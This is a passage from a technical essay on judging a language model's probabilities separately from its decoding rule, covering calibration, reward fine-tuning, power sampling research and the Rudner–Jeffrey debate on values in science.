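If a system falls short by 0.10 and the distance is known to be at most 0.01, the model can account for at most twice that distance, or 0.02, so the rule must account for at least 0.08. This limit becomes useless for long texts. Tětek and colleagues show that an error of ε at each step can add up to a distance of 1 − (1 − ε)^t after t steps. With an error of 1% per token, the limit passes 1, the most any system can lose, after 69 tokens.

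A large distance may also do no harm. In the toy example it is 0.29, but MBR decoding picks the same output from both distributions, so the distribution loss is zero and the whole shortfall of 0.663 is rule loss. This split depends on whether the rule or the distribution is replaced first. Correcting the probabilities first, while keeping MAP decoding, gains 0.508, and then changing the rule gains 0.155. The equation above counts an error in the distribution only if it would still matter under the best rule, which suits someone who is free to change the rule. Anyone who has to keep MAP decoding would learn more from correcting the probabilities first.

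A critic can estimate the average rule loss without knowing p by running both the actual rule and the optimal one on the model's probabilities and comparing their average utilities on real outcomes. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) use a similar construction to study people in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*. They turn a decision problem into a proper scoring rule by scoring each stated belief by the payoff of the action that is best under that belief. In their example, the decision is whether to salt a car park overnight. The payoff is −10 for salting it needlessly and −100 for leaving it icy. Beliefs of 1% and 5% in frost get the same score because not salting is the best action under both.

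This lets Wu and colleagues separate people who misread a forecast from people who read it correctly but chose badly. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) divides such losses further, by whether someone starts with the wrong prior belief, misreads the evidence, updates badly on it or picks the wrong action.

### Faults that cancel out

The rule loss can be negative. No output is better than a_q under the model's own probabilities, but the rule loss uses the true probabilities, under which a badly chosen output can be better than a_q.

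Suppose the hospital that treats patients whose risk is above 1/21 has a model that halves every risk, and someone has lowered the threshold for the model's scores to 1/42. A patient with a true risk of 8% gets a score of 4%. The optimal decision based on that score would be not to treat, with an expected loss of 1.60. The lower threshold leads to treatment, with an expected loss of 0.92, the lowest possible. The distribution loss is therefore 0.68, the rule loss is −0.68 and the shortfall is zero.

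The same cancellation happens for every patient, so an audit of the hospital's treatments would find nothing wrong. If the hospital corrected only the scores, it would start treating patients with true risks between 2.4% and 4.8%, who are better off without treatment. If it corrected only the threshold, it would stop treating patients with risks between 4.8% and 9.5%, who need it.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the real frequency of a disease never falls as a model's score rises, moving the threshold removes exactly as much loss as recalibrating the scores. So a successful repair doesn't show whether the scores or the threshold was at fault. If a lower threshold improves a hospital's decisions, the old threshold may have ignored how harmful each kind of error is, or the scores may be too low. Comparing the scores with observed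 frequencies can distinguish the two.

Their own breakdown of the loss avoids negative terms by using a different halfway point, the best decision based on the score alone. The extra loss of the actual decision compared with this one is the calibration regret. The extra loss of this one compared with the best decision based on the true risk is the grouping regret. Suppose half of the patients with a score of 4% have no risk at all and the other half have a risk of 8%. The score is calibrated, and treating none of them has an average loss of 0.80. Treating only the second half would have an average loss of 0.46. The difference of 0.34 is grouping regret, and no threshold can remove it, because both groups have the same score.

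Cancelling faults also occur in practice. One example is the search errors that kept beam search from returning empty translations. Nushi and colleagues found another in the captioning program. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector's word list wrongly included "computer". When workers corrected the list, the caption got worse because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead.

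Retraining the later parts of a system after such a correction doesn't always help. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes cases where a model becomes more accurate but the system gets worse, even after retraining. In one illustration, the better model's predictions are closer to the truth, but they can no longer be separated by a straight line, which is the only boundary the next model can draw. The team found the same effect in a system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images.

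### A diagnosis of speech models

In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) diagnosed five models that answer questions about recordings in this way. Each model was given clips of actors speaking and chose a letter from A to D to indicate whether the speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. The clips came from two collections, CREMA-D (4,900 clips) and VESUS (10,073 clips), and each model was tested on both. Four versions of the question rotated the emotions through the letters.

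Peng and Nuchged measured four accuracies at the token where the model gives its answer:

- the accuracy of the answer that the model generated
- the accuracy of picking the letter with the highest score, where the scores are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities
- the accuracy of a fitted rule that sees only the scores of the four letters and can reweight and shift them
- the accuracy of a similar rule that sees the model's whole internal state at that point, from which the model computes the scores

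They fitted the last two rules on labelled clips and tested them on other speakers. The difference between the last accuracy and the first splits exactly into three gaps:

state − generated = (top letter − generated) + (fitted scores − top letter) + (state − fitted scores).

The gap between the generated answer and the top letter was practically zero throughout. Peng and Nuchged call the other two gaps the decision-rule gap and the readout-coverage gap. Both were positive in all ten combinations.

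| Model and recordings | Generated answer | Fitted rule on the scores | Fitted rule on the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 0.703 | 0.900 | 0.959 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, CREMA-D | 0.527 | 0.733 | 0.871 |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 0.279 | 0.354 | 0.722 |
| Average of all ten | 0.474 | 0.571 | 0.752 |

On average, about a third of the difference between 0.474 and 0.752 came from how the scores were used, and the rest came from information the scores didn't contain. The models differed greatly, and Qwen2-Audio's scores contained nearly all the information needed. Phi-4-MM's answers were barely better than guessing, which would be right about a quarter of the time, and the best fitted rule on its scores reached only 0.354. A small neural network on the same scores reached 0.376, so the fitted rule's simplicity wasn't the obstacle, and further work on rules for Phi-4-MM's scores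 would achieve little.

The name "decision-rule gap" can mislead. If every correct answer is worth the same, picking the most probable letter is already the optimal rule for the model's probabilities. By the accounting above, the rule loss is then zero and the whole gap is distribution loss, because the probabilities of the letters are wrong. Peng and Nuchged's term refers to where a repair is possible, which need not be where the fault is, as with the hospital's threshold.

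One of their repairs needs no labels. It assumes that a model which favours a letter on average does so out of bias. For each option k, the program averages the model's probability over many clips to get m_k, then adds

b_k = −ln m_k + (the average of ln m_j over the four options)

to that option's score. This amounts to dividing each probability by the option's average and rescaling. Suppose a model's average probabilities are 0.50 for neutral, 0.20 each for happy and angry, and 0.10 for sad. For one clip it gives 0.45, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15. Dividing by the averages gives 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5, so the answer changes from neutral to sad.

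The correction makes sense only if the four emotions are about equally common. If half of the speakers really were neutral, an average probability of 0.50 for neutral would be correct, and dividing by it would damage good probabilities, much as rebalancing a medical dataset does. The two collections are nearly balanced, with no emotion making up more than 26% of the clips. Here the correction improved the generated answers by 1 to 14 percentage points in all ten combinations, and recovered 27% to 87% of the decision-rule gap. The correction needs a batch of similar clips, so it can't correct a single recording on its own.

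The readout-coverage gap is harder to interpret. If a fitted rule can recover an emotion from the internal state, the information is there, but the model may not use it. The fitted rule learns from labelled examples which directions in the state go with which emotion, whereas the model's last layer uses only the directions it learnt in training for choosing a token. The fitted rule also takes in far more numbers than the four scores, which may account for some of the gap.

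To test whether the model uses the emotional information in its internal state, Peng and Nuchged took pairs of clips in which the same actor spoke the same words with different emotions, and copied part of the state from one clip to the other. Copying the part that lines up with the answer letters changed the answer more often than copying a random part of the same size, by 2 to 36 percentage points. They then copied a part that doesn't line up with the letters but from which a fitted rule can recover the emotion, and this added at most 2 points. Copying the whole state changed between 14% and 88% of answers, so the later layers could respond to such a change. The result covers only the few directions they selected, and the model may use emotional information that is spread more widely.

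### What outputs alone leave open

All of these tests need access to some part of the system besides its final output. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained the underlying difficulty in 1906. He argued that a physicist never tests one hypothesis by itself, because a prediction always follows from several together. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but in 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. The prediction also relied on assumptions about how water acts on the particles. According to Duhem, Foucault's result therefore showed that at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction was false, but not which one.

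A critic can't tell from a bad translation alone whether the distribution or the decision rule is at fault, because the distribution, the criterion and the search produce it together. In the toy example, MAP decoding returns a blank line when the empty string has probability 0.30, and MBR decoding returns one when it has probability 0.50. The user sees the same blank line in both cases, but a better rule would fix only the first.

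Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result of this kind about goals. They describe an agent by a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer who sees only the behaviour can't work out the other two without further assumptions, because for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly that behaviour. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the agent does in every situation.

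The simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour isn't necessarily the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd explanations are always among the simplest. The agent may want nothing and act by a fixed habit. It may want whatever it does and be perfectly rational. Or it may want the opposite of whatever it does and be perfectly irrational. Each of these takes only a short program to construct from the behaviour itself. Reversing both the goals and the planner of a sensible explanation also gives one that fits equally well and is about equally simple, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who competently pursues a goal from someone who incompetently pursues its opposite.

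These results hold for programming languages in which such constructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann further conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals, and which ways of pursuing them, are reasonable.

Access to the probabilities removes much of this freedom. A critic who can read them can see whether the model gives the empty string a probability of 0.30 or 0.50, and can check the probabilities against real outcomes. The critic still has to supply a utility, but for any utility they can work out the best output and compare it with what the system returned.

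When a provider shows only text, an evaluator can partly make up for the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times. If the system draws its answers at random, 400 repetitions estimate a probability near 0.6 with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. This method usually misses rare outputs, since an output with a probability of one in a thousand will not appear in 400 draws about two-thirds of the time. If the system always returns the same answer, repetition doesn't show how the model's probability is spread across possible answers.

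A critic can also test a different decision rule using only the system's text output, for example by asking each question nine times and taking the most common answer. If the most common answer is right more often than a single answer, then taking a single answer failed to use information that the system could supply.

Hidden sampling settings make a model's distribution harder to judge. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and its only rival 0.4, and the provider samples at a temperature of 0.5. The more probable answer will then appear in 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, of replies. A model that gave that answer a probability of 0.69 and was sampled without alteration would produce the same replies. If such answers are right 60% of the time, both systems are overconfident, but only the first model's probabilities are calibrated. Users can tell the two models apart if the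 provider lets them set the temperature to 1 and doesn't alter the probabilities in any other way, because the answer would then appear in 60% of the first model's replies and 69% of the second's.

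## When fine-tuning puts the decision into the model

A provider that wants a model to favour its more probable answers can lower the sampling temperature or train the model until plain sampling gives those answers. After such training, the model's probabilities reflect both an estimate of what a writer would put next and what the provider wanted the model to do, so part of the decision has moved into the distribution.

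### How rewards reshape a distribution

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot or problem-solver by training it further, often with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training raises the probability of answers with high rewards. The reward may come from a second model that has learnt people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as comparing the final number with the known solution.

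A model trained on rewards alone may drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers often add a penalty for leaving the base model. Let π₀ be the base model's distribution, π the distribution during training and r(y) the reward for output y. The training then tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The second sum is the KL divergence of π from π₀, and β sets how much it costs. The best possible distribution is

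π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, credit this result to Korbak and colleagues. To check it, rearrange the formula to get ln π₀(y) = ln π*(y) − r(y)/β + ln Z and substitute this into J. The rewards cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y)).

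The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is smallest only when the two are equal, so π* is the unique optimum.

An editor who dislikes exclamation marks could fine-tune the model that had learnt the translators' frequencies for "bom dia", giving a reward of 1 to any greeting without them and 0 to the rest. If β is 0.5, this multiplies the probability of each rewarded greeting, relative to the unrewarded ones, by e², or about 7.4.

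| Translation | Base model | Reward | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| good morning | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| hello | 0.20 | 1 | 0.31 |
| morning! | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| hey there! | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |

Translators still write "morning!" a fifth of the time. The fine-tuned model's probability of 0.04 is a badly wrong estimate of that frequency, but it is exactly what the training was meant to produce. The reward acts as a utility, and β controls how strongly it changes the model's probabilities. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the outputs with the highest reward, and sampling from the model becomes the same as applying a decision rule.

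A critic who has both models can separate the two ingredients again, because the formula for π* also gives

β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) = r(y) − β ln Z.

For "good morning" the left side is about 0.21, and for "morning!" it is about −0.79. The difference of 1 is the editor's preference. This calculation recovers the preference exactly only if training reached its optimum and the critic knows β.

A critic who has only the trained model can't separate the base distribution from the reward. For any base distribution that gives every output some probability, there is a reward, β ln(π*/π₀), that would have produced the same trained model. A probability of 0.04 for "morning!" could mean that translators rarely write it or that an editor dislikes it. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same kind of ambiguity between an agent's goals and its planning.

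### Making the same change by training or by sampling

Now let the reward be the base model's own log-probability, multiplied by a constant:

r(y) = β(α − 1) ln π₀(y), with α greater than 1.

Then exp(r(y)/β) = π₀(y)^(α−1), and multiplying by π₀(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α.

This is the power distribution, which raises the probability of every complete output to the power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 1 nothing changes. As α grows, probability concentrates on the mode, so training with this reward gradually builds MAP decoding into the model.

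An engineer can leave the model unchanged and write a program that samples from π₀^α, or train the model towards π₀^α and sample directly from the trained model. If both succeed, users get the same outputs with the same frequencies. Someone who objected to those outputs would blame the decision rule in the first system and the model's probabilities in the second, although the systems differ only in where the engineer applied the exponent.

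*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives some evidence that training a decision rule into a model and applying the rule during sampling can replace each other in practice. Sampling sixteen candidates from an untrained model raised its score by 12.4 points. A model trained towards the power distribution gained 11.6 of those points with a single answer. Running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 more, because training had already built the rule into the model.

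### Why a low temperature does something else

A low temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but it works on one token at a time, whereas the power distribution works on whole outputs.

Suppose a model can write four two-token outputs. "ab" has a probability of 0.40, and "ba", "bb" and "bc" have 0.20 each. Let α be 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. The power distribution squares the probability of each whole output, so it favours starting with "a", which has a weight of 0.40² = 0.16, over "b", which has 3 × 0.20² = 0.12. Sampling at that temperature instead squares the probabilities of the first token, which are 0.40 for "a" and 0.60 for "b", so it favours "b" by 0.36 to 0.16.

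| Output | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| bc | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Lowering the temperature here makes the most probable output *less* probable. It rewards "b" for having many continuations, though each of them is unlikely.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, worked out what the low temperature leaves out. At each step, the power distribution gives a token a weight of

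(probability of the token)^α × ζ,

where ζ is the sum, over all ways of finishing the text after that token, of the continuation's probability raised to the power α. The first factor alone is low-temperature sampling. In the example, "a" has a single certain continuation, so its ζ is 1. "b" has three continuations with probability ⅓ each, so its ζ is 3 × (⅓)² = ⅓, which reduces its weight from 0.36 to 0.12. At the last token nothing remains to be written, and the two methods agree.

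For real text, ζ sums over more continuations than any program can list, so sampling from the power distribution is hard. The power distribution can also be far more concentrated than the original. In Aziz's "bom dia" example, squaring the probabilities of complete outputs raises the probability of "morning" from 0.006 to about 0.83.

### Is reward training just sharpening?

The reward that leads to the power distribution doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. The reward in mathematics training does, so this training could in principle teach a model to solve problems that the base model can't. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

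In tests on mathematics, programming and questions about images, models trained with rewards did better than their original versions when each had one attempt, but the original versions overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate for single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

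Both results can come from a single shift in the probabilities. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average success rate for one attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but the chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) to 23% (1 − 0.999²⁵⁶). A researcher who can check 256 answers would therefore do better with the base model, even though the trained model is better for a student who wants one answer.

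Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the model more likely to produce good answers but didn't add new ways of reasoning. They also found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although this test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. By contrast, a model that had learnt from a stronger model's written solutions stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts.

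The drop in pass@256 must come from the way real training falls short of the ideal described by π*. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, π* always gives right answers more probability than π₀ does, so ideal training could not make a model worse at the problems it was trained on.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to one such shortfall. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard training method, generates a group of answers to each problem and compares each reward r with the group's average:

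advantage = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation + a small constant).

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If every answer sampled for a problem is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain no right answer 85% of the time. Training on easier problems still changes the parameters the model uses for every problem.

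Cai and colleagues therefore trained models on a small number of solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that a model rarely solved and ten that it had not solved in 256 attempts. They trained the model on the teacher's solutions to these problems, then continued with GRPO. Averaged over five models and three sets of mathematics problems, pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above the starting models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. This fits Yue and colleagues' contrast, because the teacher's solutions could supply ideas that the model's own attempts lacked.

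Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, to pass@k itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they argue that base models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that allowing many attempts gives them more chances to do so. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once.

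They counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts. But training brought no improvement on Minerva, and the difference was small on two easier sets. They also proved that rewarding answers alone favours sound reasoning on average, if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

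Lucky guesses probably explain part of the base models' recovery on AIME, but they can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Their conclusion covers only the methods of early 2025 and models of at most 32 billion parameters, and they thought longer training or better exploration might go further.

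### Getting the same gains from the base model

If reward training mostly sharpens what the base model has learnt, sharpening the base model directly should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using the power distribution without any training, reward or answer checking.

Their program writes text in blocks of 192 tokens and revises as it goes:

1. It adds a block by sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.25.
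2. It picks a random position in the text so far and writes a new version from there to the end of the block.
3. It decides at random whether to keep the new version y′ or the old version y. The chance of keeping the new one is the smaller of 1 and p(y′)^α q(y | y′) / (p(y)^α q(y′ | y)), where q(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ from y.
4. After ten such revisions, it adds the next block.

This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which physicists developed in the 1950s. It needs only ratios of probabilities, so the program never has to compute the sum over all possible texts. In the two-token example, suppose the program draws each proposed output from the model. With α = 2, a move from "ab" to "ba" has a ratio of (0.2² × 0.4)/(0.4² × 0.2) = 0.5, so the program accepts it half the time it is proposed. It always accepts the reverse move. Over many steps, the outputs appear with the frequencies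 of the power distribution.

Karan and Du set α to 4 and compared the results with those of GRPO training on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when the model gives one final answer to each. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, HumanEval contains programming tasks, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | One plain draw | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
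|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
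| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on every test and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. It also did better than GRPO on MATH500 when given several attempts per problem, and with a large number of attempts it matched the base model. Karan and Du concluded that the abilities of base models "are underutilized at sampling time". In effect, they had kept the distribution and replaced the decision rule, and the improvement showed how much of the model's ability the old rule had left unused.

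The Phi results are less useful for this argument. That model had already been fine-tuned on instructions, and GRPO made it worse at programming, so a 60-point lead over GRPO partly reflects a failed training run.

The first column also understates what the base models can do. A single plain draw is a poor way to use a base model, as the translation experiments showed, whereas a single draw from a reward-trained model already has a decision built in. Lowering the temperature alone recovered 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Power sampling gained the other 5.8 points, but it generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

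### Whether the samplers reach their target

Talwar and colleagues dispute the explanation for these gains. They argue that existing programs don't sample from the power distribution, and that the programs work because they pick probable texts.

Metropolis–Hastings reaches its target only in the long run. When Talwar and colleagues ran it for 400 steps, it behaved much like a program that accepts a revision whenever it is more probable, and with a large α it soon got stuck. They found a similar problem in Power-SMC, a faster method that generates many texts in parallel, gives each a weight and periodically replaces low-weight texts with copies of the others. After 64 tokens, only about eight of 64 texts still carried much weight, and the final set came from just six distinct beginnings. Ji and colleagues' method estimates ζ from sample continuations, whose probabilities differ so much that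 the most probable one determines the estimate.

To test whether the target mattered, Talwar and colleagues wrote a cruder program. It generates 16 texts at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. They also fine-tuned models towards the power distribution using the log-probability reward, which avoids the sampling problem. These are the scores on MATH500 with α = 4:

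| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain draw | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Keeping the most probable texts | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning towards the power distribution | failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

The crude program came within a point of Power-SMC for all three models, which supports the claim that most of the improvement comes from selection. On GPQA, however, the program did worse than a low temperature alone for every model. The table doesn't include Karan and Du's own sampler, so the evidence against it comes from its behaviour during sampling rather than from a comparison of scores.

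The results for the fine-tuned models also complicate the conclusion that the power distribution is a poor target. Fine-tuning gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct its best score on MATH500 and, by a wide margin, its best on GPQA, where it reached 41.0% and no other method exceeded 36.5%. Fine-tuning seems to help when the model is already good at the task.

Fine-tuning the base model failed in a way familiar from machine translation. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power strengthened the usual bias towards short texts, and the model collapsed into answers that were far too short. The approximate samplers avoided this because they never got close enough to their target distribution, much as search errors had kept beam search from returning empty translations.

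Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *Sample Where You Struggle* that their method is approximate. It revises text mainly where the model is uncertain about the next token, and it omits a correction that exact sampling would need. It ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original method and scored 75.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One version tended towards more probable texts than the original sampler produced, and Guo and colleagues link this to its greater accuracy on mathematics and science. That link is easier to explain if the gains come from finding probable texts than from matching the power distribution.

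The dispute makes little practical difference to someone using a base model, because both sides agree that the model contains better answers than a plain draw usually gives. But it does affect what we can conclude about the model from the results. If selection explains the gains, they are evidence that probable texts tend to be right on these tests, and no reason to think that π₀^α describes what reward training does.

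### What calibration means after fine-tuning

Reward training can make a model more accurate and less calibrated at the same time. Imagine a set of questions that a model can't tell apart. Answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%, and the base model gives A a probability of 0.6, so it is calibrated. Training gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, which makes the average reward 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With β = 0.1, the odds of A after ideal training are

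(0.6/0.4) × exp((0.6 − 0.4)/0.1) ≈ 11.1,

so the model now answers A 92% of the time. Its accuracy rises from 52% to 58%, because it chooses the better answer more often. But anyone who reads the 0.92 as the chance that A is right will be 32 points too confident. The number has become a statement of how often the model will give that answer.

In a well-known example of this change, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after fine-tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated when judged by the meaning of their answers, but that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration. The training may still have achieved its own aim in both cases, since rewarding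 right answers does not train a model to keep its answer probabilities at 0.6.

The loss still matters to anyone who wants to use the probabilities for another decision. The patient from earlier has a viral infection with probability 0.4 or one of three bacterial infections with probability 0.2 each, and the same antibiotic treats all three. These are the numbers of the two-token example, so the power distribution with α = 2 gives the viral infection 0.57 and the bacterial ones 0.43 together. The viral infection was already the most likely diagnosis, so sharpening does no harm if the doctor only has to name that. But if withholding a needed antibiotic is as bad as giving an unnecessary one, a doctor who relied on the sharpened probabilities to choose a treatment would withhold an antibiotic that has a 60% chance of helping.

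Fine-tuning can also aim at calibration directly. Suppose a model gives an answer, then states in words the probability that the answer is right, and is rewarded for this statement with the negative Brier loss. Since the Brier loss is proper, the best policy is to state the true probability. A well-trained model could then answer A 92% of the time and write "60%" after it. The stated 60% would be calibrated, but the token probabilities for A would not be.

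A critic of a fine-tuned model therefore has to choose what to test. Comparing the 0.92 with how often A is right tests whether the probability can be used as a measure of confidence, while comparing it with how often people write A tests whether the model still predicts text. If the model's only job is to answer questions, neither test determines whether it does that job well, and the critic would do better to look at the rewards its answers earn.

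### Aziz's reassessment

Aziz says in his 2025 lecture that he no longer thinks the 2020 argument for unbiased samples works for modern models. Developers first train these models on as much text as they can collect, then on translations and many other tasks, synthetic data and people's preferences. Some of these stages use text that other models generated, often with unpublished changes to the sampling settings.

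The result of this fine-tuning does not correspond to any single population of human translations. Aziz writes that the probabilistic view of such a model "is itself losing coherence", and that arguing for any one method as "the principled choice" has become practically meaningless. He welcomes this because people now have to find better reasons for their choices.

Because "no sampler is privileged", he advises researchers to test how samples behave with each model and each kind of data. He still recommends using samples to support a decision rule, and he favours rules such as MBR decoding that take account of similarities between outputs. But MBR decoding treats samples as stand-ins for the right answer, and fine-tuning can make a model produce one answer far more often than that answer is right. The samples will then agree with one another and give that answer a high expected utility, whether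 or not it is right. Researchers can detect this mistake only by comparing the samples with answers from outside the model.

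## Can probabilities be judged apart from decisions?

Criticising a model's probabilities separately from the decision rule assumes that people can judge the probabilities without knowing how anyone will use them. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about a similar assumption, that scientists can do their work without making moral judgements. Machine learning has a technical version of the dispute. A model that can't fit the data exactly has to be wrong somewhere, and where its errors do the least harm depends on the decision.

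### Accepting a hypothesis and stating its probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science. He reasoned that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that it is probable enough. How probable is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. In Rudner's example, we would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

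He thought this was a better argument than the familiar one that values influence which problems scientists study. Opponents could answer the familiar argument by saying that scientists choose a problem before the scientific work starts, but accepting hypotheses is part of that work.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. How serious a mistake about its safety would be depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis that the batch is safe doesn't include that information.

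Suppose tests give a 99% probability that a batch of vaccine is safe. If giving a child a bad vaccine is 1,000 times as bad as withholding a good one, a doctor needs a probability above 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. If the ratio for monkeys is 10, a vet needs only 10/11, or about 91%. So the vet should use the batch, but the doctor shouldn't. If a scientist simply accepts the hypothesis that the batch is safe, that misleads the doctor, while rejecting it, as the strictest standard would require, misleads the vet. If the scientist reports the 99% instead, each of them can apply their own threshold.

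Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted a second hypothesis, that the first has probability p. If accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, then determining its probability does too.

Rudner's answer, taken literally, starts a regress, because the scientist would also need to know how probable it is that the probability is p. Jeffrey replied that it is no more the scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. This is plausible for a person's own degree of belief, because someone can be 99% confident without first accepting the statement "I am 99% confident". But Jeffrey counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that the view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that textbooks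 print Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability. He wrote only that "we seem to have been driven to" the view, though later writers often credit him with a firmer position, as Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning*.

Rudner's answer is stronger when the probability comes from a trained model, because engineers had to choose the data, the kind of model and the training loss, and then decide that the result was good enough to release. If other reasonable choices had given 99.95% for the vaccine, the doctor would have used it.

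Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives this part of Rudner's argument for scientists who advise governments. She appeals to the difference between private and public decisions, and to the form in which advisers must report results. For example, an adviser with a fairly exact degree of belief may still have to choose between writing "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Near the border between the two, it would be hard to choose without thinking about how readers will act on the word.

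### Values that are not ethical

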